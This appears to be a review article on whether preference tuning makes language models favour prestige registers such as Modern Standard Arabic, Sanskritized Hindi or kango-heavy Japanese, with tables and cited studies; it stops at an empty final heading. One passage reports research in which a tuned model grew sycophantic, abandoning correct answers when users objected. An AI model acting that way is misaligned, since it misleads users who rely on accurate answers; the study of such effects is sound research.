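# Do preference-tuned language models favour prestige registers in languages other than English?

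## Prestige registers and preference tuning

A register is a variety of a language used in a particular kind of situation, such as a legal contract, a lecture or a chat between friends. A prestige register is one that a community associates with education, authority or religion, whether or not anybody speaks it at home. Preference tuning is a stage of training that moves a language model towards the answers that human or AI judges prefer. If the judges prefer educated-sounding answers, this training could push models towards prestige registers. The effect would matter most where the educated and everyday varieties differ greatly, as with Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and spoken Arabic, or where a language has both formal and everyday words for many of the same things, as Hindi and Japanese do.

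### Register, prestige and diglossia

English has a mild version of the same thing. Much of its everyday vocabulary is Germanic and much of its learned vocabulary comes from Latin. "Begin" and "commence" mean the same, for example, but "commence" sounds more official. Peter Smith, in eCampusOntario's *§5. The Unique Nature of English*, lists the pair among what he calls learned variants. He also finds that words of Latin origin make up about 10% of the nursery rhyme "Hey, diddle, diddle", 9.3% of the King James version of Psalm 23, and 44.2% (with Greek included) of a modern job advertisement. This share is only a rough measure of how high a text's register is, because plain words like "wall" and "dish" also come from Latin.

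Prestige depends on what speakers think of a variety, while a standard variety is one that grammars, dictionaries and schools have fixed. The prestige variety is often the standard one, but it doesn't have to be.

Some communities use two varieties of a language in different situations, with a much wider gap between high and low than in English. Linguists call this diglossia. Ferguson (1959), in *Diglossia*, drew the concept from four cases: Arabic, Modern Greek, Swiss German and Haitian Creole. In each he found a high variety (H) for sermons, political speeches, university lectures, news and even personal letters, and a low variety (L) for talk with family, friends and colleagues. Children pick up L at home and learn H mainly at school. Nobody uses H for ordinary conversation, and a person who tries it while shopping invites ridicule. In Ferguson's Greek example, diners read *inos* (wine)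 on the menu but asked the waiter for *krasi*. He considered English pairs such as "purchase" and "buy" a weaker parallel, because people write and say both words and the scale from formal to informal is continuous.

Ferguson observed that many speakers preferred to hear a political speech, a lecture or a poem in H even when they would have understood it better in L. He also observed that educated Arabs often maintained that they never used L, even though they used it constantly. So when a study asks speakers which of two texts is better, their answers may not match what they understand best or what they would actually say.

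### From base model to assistant

An assistant starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

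Those later stages together make up post-training. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In preference tuning, which follows, judges compare replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which reply judges would prefer, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, reports that a reward model is trained on thousands of ranked comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. Many recent recipes then add reinforcement learning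 on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, treats SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning as separate steps. When developers release the model after each step, outsiders can look for the step at which a habit appeared.

Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style, while SFT teaches format and the basics of following instructions. This is partly because SFT makes a particular next token more likely, while preference tuning compares whole replies and pushes the model away from the rejected one as well as towards the chosen one. Register is a feature of the whole reply, so preference tuning is a sensible place to look for a change in it.

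However, the judges are often language models. Lambert reports that AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones in SFT, but that the picture for preference data is mixed, and leading labs still guard their human comparisons as a competitive asset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data for Olmo 3. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen reply simply comes from a large model (Qwen3-32B) and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family (Qwen3-0.6B). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs.

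### Where a taste for one register could enter

A preference for H could enter at any of these steps, beginning with pretraining, which produces the base model. People in a diglossic community do most of their writing in H, so the pretraining text probably contains far more H than L. The model also learns which register goes with each kind of document. A question followed by a careful answer may look more like a textbook than a conversation, which could lead the model to answer in H.

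In SFT, the model copies the register of the example replies, whoever wrote them. If a stronger model wrote them, the new model picks up that model's habits without anyone having chosen this.

Preference tuning could favour prestige registers more directly, through the raters' own preferences. Nath, in a pilot study for the journal *Current Research in Social Psychology*, found that people judged users of formal words more competent than users of informal ones. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, suggest that hurried, badly paid raters may go by particular words because words are quicker to check than content. Their own test of this idea was inconclusive. They asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of scientific abstracts, where one abstract in each pair contained words that ChatGPT overuses, and found no significant preference overall. Participants tended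 to prefer the other abstract when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with AI.

Models could also learn a high register as a side effect of something else that judges reward. Lambert lists length and formatting among the known biases in preference data, and a long, orderly answer is also likely to be formal.

The last route does not require raters to prefer formal language. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. The rate in OLMo-3-7B rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, although they found no overt instance of the behaviour in the preference data. The increase came from the contrast between the two models that wrote the replies, the larger of which was far more sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues trained on the large-versus-small pairs with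 the labels reversed, the rate dropped to 0.6%. Plain SFT on the chosen replies produced less than half of DPO's increase. Register could plausibly shift in the same way. If large models write more formally than small ones, a model trained on the contrast would become more formal. This is a conjecture by analogy, since the experiment concerned sycophancy.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

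The statement that preference tuning makes models favour prestige registers combines three claims, about how strongly models favour these registers, whether tuning is the cause, and what exactly the training favours. Different kinds of study test different claims. The available studies compare models before and after tuning, run experiments on raters and reward models, audit model output, count words in published text, or examine models' internals.

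The claim about level is that models write in a higher register than people would in the same situation. Testing it requires comparing model text with human text written in the same situation. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares models with people separately in conversation, creative writing, academic prose and other registers. Every model used longer words than people did on every dataset. Models also used more nominalizations, nouns such as "decision" that derive from verbs, everywhere except in creative writing by the Qwen models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) controls the situation more tightly by comparing people's own essay drafts with versions that three models had edited. The edits cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and raised adjectives by 57 to 90%. These results are good reasons to think that models write English more formally than people do. However,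 word length and noun counts are only proxies for prestige, because text can score high on both without being in a prestige register.

The human baseline is harder to establish for a diglossic language. Arab journalists write news articles in MSA, so a model that does the same has shown no bias. An MSA reply to a dialect message about what to cook for dinner is more likely to show bias, but the right comparison is still debatable. In Ferguson's scheme, a personal letter calls for H and a conversation with a friend calls for L, and a typed exchange with a chatbot resembles both. An audit can reduce this problem by specifying the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, a study of models' values in which the models reasoned as if writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. They note that specifying the task also fixes the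 register and the audience.

An audit of a finished chatbot cannot establish that preference tuning, rather than pretraining or SFT, moved the model to a higher register. That requires, at minimum, testing the same model after each stage of training, with the same prompts in the same chat format. Comparing a base model with its finished version is not enough, because it does not separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning. Juzek and Ward, for example, found that the chat version of Llama 2 predicted ChatGPT's abstracts much better than the base version did, but could conclude only that fine-tuning and RLHF might both contribute. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also points to post-training in general, since the model closest to human style overall was a base version of Llama 3.1. However, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports that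 all 13 models it covers, including base models, departed from human usage on at least 15 of 24 stylistic features, so a model's style can differ from human style before preference tuning.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to establishing the causal claim, though only for English. It used the same requests written in several varieties to measure convergence, the movement of a reply towards the way the user talks, at each training stage of 10 open model lineages. On its scale, 1 means that the replies to two versions of a request differ as much as the requests themselves, and 0 means that they do not differ at all. For British spelling, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 0.171 as a base model to 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. The preference stage lowered convergence to informal English in all 10 lineages, while replies to formal requests still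 matched their formality. Preference tuning therefore seems to remove casual language from English replies, but SFT also contributes. Pretraining matters too, because the base model already matched the more prestigious varieties more than the stigmatized ones, and post-training lowered the amount of matching without creating that order.

Changing a model's register by retraining it on different preference data would provide even stronger evidence. Kou and colleagues tried this by adding pairs to a small model's preference data in which the chosen reply used African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Convergence rose only when the added pairs made up a third of the data. Preference data can therefore change a model's register, but we cannot tell from this experiment which features of ordinary preference data do so.

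Even if preference tuning did raise the register of Arabic or Hindi replies, it would be unclear whether the training favours prestige, the variety that people write most, or the one with a standard spelling. In diglossia, the high variety has all three advantages, whereas Ferguson found no settled spelling for the low variety in any of his four cases. A model could drift towards Modern Standard Arabic simply because its training text contains more of it, or because consistent spelling is easier to predict.

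Only cases where prestige and these other properties do not coincide can distinguish between the explanations. English is one such case. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that most models answer in American English by default, and that asking for British English weakens this tendency but does not always remove it. Yet Kou and colleagues, drawing on studies of speakers' attitudes, put British English at the top of their prestige ranking. Prestige on that ranking therefore cannot explain the American default, and the quantity of American text is a more likely reason.

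Arabic may offer another test, because MSA is not the only prestigious variety. Abd-El-Jawad (1987), in *Cross-dialectal variation in Arabic*, objects to equating "prestige" with "standard". He describes speakers who drop a local form that is identical to MSA and adopt a dominant local group's form that differs from it. A model that tracked prestige as these speakers do would sometimes prefer a respected city dialect to MSA in casual talk, whereas one that tracked the volume of writing would rarely do so. Hindi and Japanese offer a different advantage, because the high word and the everyday word usually both have a standard spelling. This leaves frequency as the main rival explanation, and researchers can control for it by matching words for frequency.

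Kou and colleagues found that, after adjusting for how likely each reply already was, the DPO step favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all 10 lineages. This could reflect a preference for prestige, but the prestigious varieties in their materials differ from American English in spelling, while the stigmatized ones differ in grammar and vocabulary. They acknowledge that the design cannot separate the effects of social prestige and type of feature. A model might accept "colour" more readily than a missing verb ending regardless of the prestige of either variety.

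## The high and low registers of Arabic, Hindi-Urdu and Japanese

The differences between high and low registers vary across Arabic, Hindi-Urdu and Japanese, as they do across varieties of English. High and low Arabic differ in both grammar and vocabulary, while speakers of Hindi-Urdu and Japanese keep nearly the same grammar and raise their register mainly by choosing other words. The languages also differ in who can use the high register, how people learn it and what listeners infer from it. A method that detects high register in one language can therefore easily fail in another.

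### Arabic: two grammars and a middle ground

In Ferguson's full definition of diglossia, the high variety is also strictly codified and has a large and respected literature. He distinguished Arabic from languages like Persian. Standard Persian is close to what people in Tehran speak at home, but no group of Arabs speaks a variety that close to standard Arabic at home.

The high and low varieties of Arabic differ widely in grammar. Nouns in the high variety, which Ferguson called Classical Arabic and whose modern form is MSA, take one of three case endings depending on their role in the sentence. The dialects have no case endings, and their word order and connecting words differ too. The varieties share most of their vocabulary but have different words for many everyday ideas. In Cairo conversation, "now" is *dilwaʾti*, "shoe" is *gazma* and "went" is *rāḥ*; in writing, they are *al-āna*,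 *ḥidhāʾ* and *dhahaba*. One such word is enough to mark a whole sentence as high or low. Newspapers of Ferguson's time replaced a speaker's *shāf* ("saw") with the high word *raʾā* even in quotations, so quoted conversation was poor evidence of how people talked.

Because schools teach the high variety as a set of rules, hardly anyone is as comfortable in it as in their own dialect. Some Arab countries banned secondary-school teachers from using dialect, yet Ferguson reported that teachers often spent a considerable part of their time explaining high-variety material in it. People with a limited grasp of the high variety still tended to consider it more beautiful and more logical. A speaker might say, in dialect, that somebody "doesn't know Arabic", meaning that the person doesn't know the high variety. People hold this attitude more strongly because the high variety is the language of the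 Qur'an and is common to all Arab countries, whereas each dialect belongs to a region.

Arabic speakers use more than two registers. Ferguson described a middle form, common in semi-formal talk and between speakers of different dialects, which combines a highly classical vocabulary with few or no case endings and a mostly colloquial grammar. *A language ideological approach*, a later critique, argues that most native speakers take diglossia for granted even though it does not fit linguists' descriptions of how people use Arabic. The low varieties also differ in prestige. Cairo Arabic serves as a conversational standard for Egypt, and Ferguson noted that educated people from Upper Egypt had to learn an approximation of it. A chatbot that replied to them in Cairo Arabic would avoid MSA but would still use a more prestigious dialect than theirs.

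### Hindi and Urdu: one base, two high registers

Hindi and Urdu share a colloquial base, which linguists often call Hindustani. *Distinguishing Romanized Hindi from Romanized Urdu* (Nielsen, Kirov and Roark, 2023) notes that it can be hard to tell at first which of the two someone is speaking informally. The formal registers differ much more. Formal Hindi takes its learned words from Sanskrit and is written in Devanagari, while formal Urdu takes them from Persian and Arabic and is written in a form of the Arabic script.

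Encyclopaedia Iranica's *India xviii. Persian Elements in Indian Languages* explains how one language came to have two high registers. After the Muslim conquests from the 13th century onwards, Persian became the main language of administration and literature in much of northern and central India, and many Hindus in government service learned it. Meanwhile, a common spoken language full of Persian words grew out of the dialects around Lahore and Delhi. The elites of the Muslim courts developed Urdu from it as a literary language, first in the Deccan in the south and later in Delhi and Lucknow.

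In the 19th century the British made Urdu a vernacular standard alongside English. Supporters of Hindi challenged this with growing success. Their Hindi had the same structure as Urdu, but they wrote it in Devanagari, the script associated with Sanskrit, and replaced Persian words with tatsamas, which are words borrowed from Sanskrit in their learned form. *Agni* ("fire") is a tatsama, while the everyday word *āg* comes from the same Sanskrit original but changed as it passed down through speech. The dispute was also about religion, because some people on each side wanted Hindi to be the language of Hindus and Urdu the language of Muslims. They never fully succeeded, but Urdu became an official language of Pakistan and Hindi of India, and the presence of Persian words is still used to tell the two apart.

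Many Persian words stayed in everyday use in both Hindi and Urdu. The encyclopaedia's examples include *shahr* ("city"), *kāghaz* ("paper"), *hazār* ("thousand") and *lekin* ("but"), which do not sound literary to Hindi speakers. Formal Urdu also uses less common Perso-Arabic words, such as *taraqqī-pazīr mamālik* ("developing countries"). Perso-Arabic origin is therefore a sign of ordinary language in Hindi but often of literary language in Urdu. A Hindi writer can raise the register by replacing a Perso-Arabic word with a tatsama, as when *kitāb* ("book") becomes *pustak*, while an Urdu writer raises it by adding rarer Perso-Arabic words.

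*A Pāṇinian Foundation for Indic Language Processing* (Banerjee and Varshney, 2026) describes the high varieties of Hindi and Urdu as mutually unintelligible, although the grammar stays the same across all registers. The claim about grammar is slightly too simple for Urdu, since its formal writers also borrow Persian noun phrases. "United Nations" is *aqwām-e muttahida* in Urdu, with a Persian linking vowel and the adjective after the noun, but *sanyukt rāshtra* in Hindi, with the adjective first. Still, the grammatical differences between registers in either language are much smaller than those between MSA and a dialect. Someone who speaks Hindi at home can follow the structure of a formal sentence and have trouble only with the nouns.

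People learn these nouns at school and from news, official documents and literature, so education matters here too. But the high registers also carry associations that MSA lacks. According to the encyclopaedia, Persian forms in South Asia still symbolize the refinement of Indo-Muslim court culture, while the variety of Hindi that most strictly excludes Persian words is the one most closely identified with Hindu nationalism. An assistant that always replaced *kitāb* with *pustak* could sound educated to one reader and political to another.

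Bakowski (2026), in *The power of context*, tested whether Hindi words from Sanskrit are still used differently from those from Persian or Arabic. He chose 135 pairs of near-synonyms, one of each origin, and represented each word by the words that tend to occur within five words of it in a corpus of about 768 million words. A classifier given only this information identified the origin of words it had not seen in training about 88% of the time, though it often misclassified about a fifth of the words. Near-synonyms of different origin therefore appear in systematically different contexts, but these contexts reflect topic and religion as well as register. Bakowski also remarks that the Sanskrit synonym sometimes sounds unnatural where the Perso-Arabic one is normal, and vice versa.

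### Japanese and Korean: origin, formality and politeness

Japanese dictionaries classify words by origin. Wago are native words, including all the grammatical particles, most adjectives and much of the basic vocabulary. Kango are words of Chinese origin, and gairaigo are loans from other languages, today mostly English. Many meanings have both a native and a Chinese-derived word. People *kau* ("buy") a coat, for example, while a company's report might use *kōnyū suru* ("purchase"). Kango owe part of their prestige to the long use of Chinese as a model for serious writing. Ogiso (2020) notes in *Stylistic differences across time and register in Japanese texts* that most surviving non-literary documents from early periods are in a classical Chinese style.

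Ogiso counted words by origin in samples of modern Japanese from 1971 to 2008. Hybrids, proper nouns, punctuation and unclassified items make up the remaining percentages.

| Genre (Ogiso) | Kango | Wago | Other loans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Government white papers | 40.4% | 41.1% | 2.0% |
| Newspapers | 30.5% | 46.7% | 2.7% |
| Magazines | 20.2% | 55.4% | 4.4% |
| Blogs | 16.3% | 55.7% | 3.6% |
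| Speech, mainly monologues such as lectures | 16.2% | 77.7% | 2.4% |
| Books | 16.1% | 66.2% | 1.7% |
| Questions and answers on Yahoo! Chiebukuro | 14.7% | 65.0% | 3.1% |

The kango share clearly separates white papers and newspapers from the rest. It is much less useful for separating books, blogs and speech, whose lower shares differ by less than a percentage point. Punctuation also affects the comparison, because the totals include it and the speech transcripts have none. Without punctuation, proper nouns and unclassified items, Ogiso's counts give a kango share of 48% for white papers and 17% for speech.

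Particles matter even more, because they are all native and occur in almost every sentence, so they raise the wago share whatever the register. 山崎 (Yamazaki, 2013) left particles, auxiliary verbs and proper nouns out of the count in *『現代日本語書き言葉均衡コーパス』語彙表 ver.1.0 解説*, a guide to word lists from a corpus of about 105 million words. Wago then made up 49.7% of running words and kango 43.5%. Other loans were 4.9% of running words but 18.6% of distinct words, so there are many of them and each is fairly rare. If more than two in five content words in ordinary written Japanese are kango, most kango cannot be especially high in register. 黄 (Huang, 2025) notes in *朝日新聞「天声人語」(2015〜2024年)に見る和語・漢語・外来語の使用実態*, a study of a newspaper column, that counts based on recent data are still not very common.

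A high kango share can also come from the subject matter. 小磯, 小木曽 (Koiso, Ogiso) and colleagues, in *コーパスに基づく多様なジャンルの文体比較*, compared 150 samples from each of seven genres. White papers had a high share partly because of technical compounds, such as the term for a nuclear fuel processing facility, which counts as several kango. But parliamentary debates and academic talks were closer to newspapers in kango share than in noun share, which suggests that the speakers also preferred kango where wago were available. Questions and answers on a website contained more kango than novels did, which Koiso and colleagues attribute to careful wording in the questions and specialist content in the answers. A chatbot's replies could have a high kango share for the same reasons.

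All Japanese speakers can use some kango, even without formal schooling. Children say *gakkō* ("school") and *denwa* ("telephone") before they can write either word, and they learn more bookish kango later, through reading and lessons in Chinese characters. These bookish words sound official or specialist, but unlike MSA they are not associated with a sacred text, and they do not divide religious communities as Sanskrit and Persian words can.

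Japanese speakers can be polite without using more kango. They can show respect for a listener with the verb endings *-masu* and *desu*, and with special respectful or humble verbs. Some nouns also take the prefix *o-* or *go-*, as in *o-kashi* ("sweets") and *go-hōbi* ("reward"). 滝島 (Takishima), in *日常会話における「美化語」の使用傾向の分析*, explains that speakers use these prefixed nouns sometimes out of regard for the listener, and sometimes to preserve their own dignity or make the thing sound nicer. *Kinō kaimashita* ("I bought it yesterday") is polite and uses only native words. *Sakujitsu kōnyū shita* has the same meaning and uses kango for "yesterday" and "purchase", but its plain ending would be too blunt to use with a customer. A model can therefore learn to be polite in Japanese without moving to a higher register of vocabulary.

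Korean closely parallels Japanese. It has native words, Sino-Korean words and newer loans, and the Sino-Korean word is often the more formal of a pair. For example, *guiphada* ("purchase"), from the same Chinese characters as Japanese *kōnyū*, is more formal than native *sada* ("buy"). Korean speakers also mark politeness through verb endings, which combine with both native and Sino-Korean words. Modern Korean text is almost entirely in the Korean alphabet, so a program has to look up a word's origin in a dictionary, whereas Chinese characters in Japanese text give at least a rough clue.

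### One sentence in high and low versions

The sentence "We need help now" has a formal and an everyday version in each of these languages. The table shows how many words come from the source of each language's learned vocabulary and, separately, how many are formal in use. The count by origin does not apply to Arabic, because its formal and everyday varieties both take nearly all their words from Arabic itself.

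| Variety | Sentence | Word for word | Learned source | Formal in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | *naḥtāju ilā l-musāʿadati l-āna* | we-need to the-help now | n/a | 2 of 4 |
| Cairo Arabic | *iḥna miḥtagīn musaʿda dilwaʾti* | we needing help now | n/a | 0 of 4 |
| Sanskritized Hindi | *hamẽ abhī sahāytā kī āvashyaktā hai* | to-us now help of need is | 2 of 6 (tatsama) | 2 of 6 |
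| Persianized Urdu | *hamẽ abhī imdād darkār hai* | to-us now help necessary is | 2 of 5 (Perso-Arabic) | 2 of 5 |
| Everyday Hindi-Urdu | *hamẽ abhī madad chāhie* | to-us now help necessary | 0 of 4 (tatsama), 1 of 4 (Perso-Arabic) | 0 of 4 |
| Formal Japanese | *genzai enjo ga hitsuyō da* | at-present help (subject) necessary is | 3 of 5 (kango) | 2 of 5 |
| Everyday Japanese | *ima tasuke ga iru* | now help (subject) need | 0 of 4 (kango) | 0 of 4 |
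| Formal Korean | *hyeonjae jiwon-i piryohada* | at-present help-(subject) necessary | 3 of 3 (Sino-Korean) | 2 of 3 |
| Everyday Korean | *jigeum doum-i piryohae* | now help-(subject) necessary | 2 of 3 (Sino-Korean) | 0 of 3 |

In the Arabic pair, only *ilā* ("to") and *al-āna* ("now") are distinctly high-register words. The words for "need" and "help" have close relatives in the Cairo sentence, but their form is high, including the final vowels *-u* and *-i*. Arabic writing normally omits short vowels, so a reader or a program has to recognize MSA from other clues.

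The Hindi-Urdu rows show why a count of Perso-Arabic words is hard to interpret. *Madad* and *imdād* both mean "help" and come from the same Arabic root, but *madad* is everyday and *imdād* is formal. Someone who measured the formality of Urdu by counting Perso-Arabic words would wrongly treat *madad* as formal. Tatsamas are not reliably formal either, since *nadī* ("river") and *phal* ("fruit") are the ordinary Hindi words.

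*Hitsuyō* ("necessary") causes the same problem in Japanese. It is a kango, but *ima tasuke ga hitsuyō da* is normal in conversation. In Korean, its counterpart *piryo* and the usual word for "now", *jigeum*, are both Sino-Korean, so two thirds of the everyday sentence is of Chinese origin. The percentage also depends on what counts as a word, since kango make up 60% of the formal Japanese sentence if the particle *ga* and the verb *da* are included and 100% if they aren't.

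Counting kango (Sino-Japanese words) would also miss literary words of native origin. *Izanau* and *sasou* are both native Japanese verbs for "invite", but *izanau* is literary and *sasou* is the everyday word.

### Requirements for a valid measure

A measure of register in Arabic has to place sentences on a scale, because a label of Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) or dialect cannot describe the forms in between. It should use grammar as well as vocabulary and treat words common to both varieties as neutral. Automatic dialectness scores, which rate how far a sentence is from MSA, come close to this. The scale also needs examples from many regions, or it will score sentences as less dialectal than they are when their dialect looks unlike Cairo's. Dialect spelling also varies, which makes measurement harder.

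For Hindi and Urdu, the best starting point is sets of synonyms, such as *madad*, *sahāytā* and *imdād*, rated for formality separately in each language. The sets should also include English words, because mixing with English is especially common in urban speech and on social media, as Banerjee and Varshney note. A model that replaced "school" with the tatsama *vidyālay* would raise the register without removing any Persian words.

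Existing word lists are not quite suited to measuring formality in Hindi. Nielsen and colleagues collected 147 word pairs from linguists, including *shunya* and *sifar* ("zero"), but chose them to tell Hindi from Urdu. A text full of the Hindi words on the list is probably Hindi, but those words are little help in judging how formal it is. Bakowski's pairs are more suitable because both words occur in Hindi, although he had to rely partly on intuition to select them. He also had to exclude lookalikes such as *dam*, which means "spirit" or "life" as a Persian word and "self-control" as a Sanskrit one. He had to standardize spellings too, because Hindi writers often leave out the dots that mark Persian sounds.

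A Japanese measure should compare texts on the same topic and look at choices between interchangeable words, such as *ima* and *genzai*. Compounds can distort the measure. The corpora that Ogiso used split the name of Japan's national language institute into four short words, so a text that mentions the institute often will look more formal than it is. Leaving out nouns is one way to avoid this. In *「動詞･副詞･形容語の和語対非和語語種比率」(RJF)による現代日本語文体の計量的比較考察*, 蓮井 (Hasui) measured the share of native words among verbs, adverbs and adjectives only. Across six works that she had sorted into soft, intermediate and hard styles, this share correlated with style. Six works are too few to establish the method, but it avoids the main distortion from technical topics. Researchers should record polite endings and honorifics separately.

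In any of these languages, researchers could rely less on word origin to identify register if they asked people directly where they use a word. Chen and Asahara (2023), in *Word Familiarity Rate Estimation for Japanese Functional Words*, collected ratings from 3,566 people on whether they know, write, read, say or hear 6,396 forms, with at least 50 raters per form. These were function words, but the same questions would work for nouns and verbs. A word that people often read but rarely say is a good candidate for a high-register word, whatever its origin. In Arabic, researchers would need to check the ratings against recordings, because many of Ferguson's educated speakers denied using the dialect they spoke all day.

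## Models compared before and after tuning

If preference tuning raises a model's register, the model should answer the same prompts more formally after that stage than before it. Few studies make this comparison. The best one on Arabic compares base models with finished assistants, so it measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The studies that separate the two stages are about English. Tuned models mostly use less dialect and less casual language than base models, but the results do not fit the simple explanation that preference tuning teaches a model to favour prestige registers.

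### How formal base models are

A base model has had no preference tuning, so any lean towards formal language must come from pretraining. *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?* (Ersoy, Vizcarra and colleagues, 2023) measured this lean in two families of base models, BLOOM and XGLM. The researchers had the models continue openings of a few words that fit formal and informal text equally well, such as the Arabic for "when", "yes" or "if". A native or proficient speaker, who did not see the opening, then labelled each text as formal, informal or too incoherent to judge. An Arabic text counted as informal if it contained even one dialect word.

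The table shows the percentage of formal texts minus the percentage of informal ones, so a positive number means a formal lean.

| Language (Ersoy and colleagues) | BLOOM 3B | BLOOM 7.1B | XGLM 2.9B | XGLM 7.5B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arabic | 100 | 100 | 92 | 83 |
| Bengali | −6 | −3 | −3 | 33 |
| English | −6 | −13 | 14 | 8 |
| French | −1 | 14 | 41 | 32 |
| Spanish | 79 | 67 | 58 | 45 |

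Every coherent Arabic text from BLOOM was in MSA. Ersoy and colleagues conclude that both families tend towards formal text in all five languages, but in their results BLOOM leaned slightly informal in English and Bengali. Words of Sanskrit origin sound formal in Bengali, much as they do in Hindi, so a prestigious learned vocabulary evidently does not guarantee that a model will default to formal text.

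The kind of text in the training data is a more likely explanation. The largest source of BLOOM's Arabic was a collection of datasets that consists mostly of Modern Standard Arabic. In English and French, many of BLOOM's informal texts were invented dialogues, while many of the Spanish texts resembled news or Wikipedia articles.

Ersoy and colleagues also tried longer openings from formal and informal sources. When the opening was in dialect, BLOOM continued informally 55% of the time in the 3B version and 51% in the 7.1B version. The two versions of XGLM did so 61% and 77% of the time. With informal English openings, all four models stayed informal at least 84% of the time. BLOOM switched from dialect to MSA in about half of cases without any preference tuning, so if a chatbot built on it did the same, tuning would not be the cause.

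These numbers are rough because one person labelled most of the texts in each language. When two more people labelled a sample of 50, the observed agreement was above 59% in every language the team reported. Ersoy and colleagues suggested studying the effect of RLHF in future work.

### Arabic before and after post-training

Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) studied this question in Arabic in *AL-QASIDA*. They tested nine models. Six were the base and post-trained versions of Cohere's Command-R and Command-R+ and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The other three were OpenAI's GPT-4o and two models that specialize in Arabic, AceGPT and SILMA. All nine are now at least two years old.

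The test covered the dialects of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco. Robinson and colleagues took dialect sentences from travel phrases, wiki text, tweets and song lyrics, and put each into an instruction such as "Reply to this thread" or "Write a story beginning with this line". Native speakers had translated the instructions into each dialect. The prompts did not say which variety to use, so the test measured whether the model would respond in the user's dialect. In a separate task, English prompts named the dialect to use in the reply.

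To score the replies, the team combined two programs. One rates dialectness from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for fully dialectal text, whatever the dialect. The other estimates the probability that a text comes from a particular country, but cannot tell MSA from dialect. The ADI2 score is their product:

ADI2 = dialectness × probability of the right country

Suppose a reply to an Egyptian user scores 0.8 for dialectness and has a 0.6 probability of being Egyptian. Its ADI2 score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An equally dialectal reply that looks Syrian, with a 0.1 probability of being Egyptian, scores 0.08. A reply in pure MSA scores 0 whatever its probability of being Egyptian. Neighbouring dialects share many sentences, so Robinson and colleagues also calculated a more lenient score that adds up the probabilities for a whole region. If the first reply had a further 0.3 probability of being Sudanese, its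 regional score would be 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.72.

Almost all the ADI2 scores were below 0.5. On the dialect prompts, the base version of Command-R+ and both versions of Llama 3.1 scored highest, followed by the base version of Command-R. The post-trained Command models usually scored lower than their base versions, GPT-4o and AceGPT also usually scored lower than the base Command models, and SILMA came last. Scores were even lower on the English prompts, where only GPT-4o scored above 0.13, and only for half of the dialects.

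The low scores mostly came from replies in MSA rather than in the wrong dialect. Robinson and colleagues support this with a correlation of 0.91 between dialectness and ADI2 on the dialect prompts, but dialectness is one of the two numbers that make up ADI2, which weakens this evidence. The distribution of dialectness is more convincing, because most replies scored at or near 0 and only an occasional one was dialectal. Writing the prompt in a stronger dialect helped only a little, with a rank correlation of 0.31 between the dialectness of the prompt and that of the reply.

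In one conversation with GPT-4o, the default persisted even though a member of the team wrote in Egyptian Arabic and kept asking for replies in the same dialect. The first three words of the third reply scored 93% for dialectness, but the rest scored 9%. The user was not satisfied until the seventh reply, which scored 75%.

The Command results suggest that post-training can push a model towards MSA. However, Llama 3.1 did about as well after post-training as before, and its 8-billion-parameter assistant beat the 104-billion-parameter Command-R+. It also had the highest average dialectness of any model in any condition, at 61.4% on Egyptian tweets. So turning a base model into an assistant does not inevitably push it towards MSA, though the study does not establish what Meta did differently.

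Robinson and colleagues suspect that the data is the cause. They note that existing human-labelled Arabic is mostly Modern Standard Arabic and that newly collected examples tend to have an official tone. Such data could affect a model through supervised fine-tuning as easily as through preference tuning.

The tuned models could write dialect reasonably well when they used it. Two native speakers of Egyptian Arabic and one of Syrian Arabic rated replies from GPT-4o and the base and tuned versions of Command-R+, with 50 prompts per model. The tuned models wrote fluent Arabic and did what the prompt asked, but mostly in the wrong variety. The base model was closer to the right dialect but was less fluent and often failed to do what the prompt asked. The raters did not score any model's more dialectal replies significantly lower for fluency.

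Robinson and colleagues also raised Command-R+'s scores on both tasks and in every genre just by putting five example exchanges in the prompt. Post-training had apparently changed what the model did by default without removing its ability to write dialect. Further training may be less reliable. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), for example, fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B made its dialect more fluent but left its register scores low.

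### Why base models are a poor baseline

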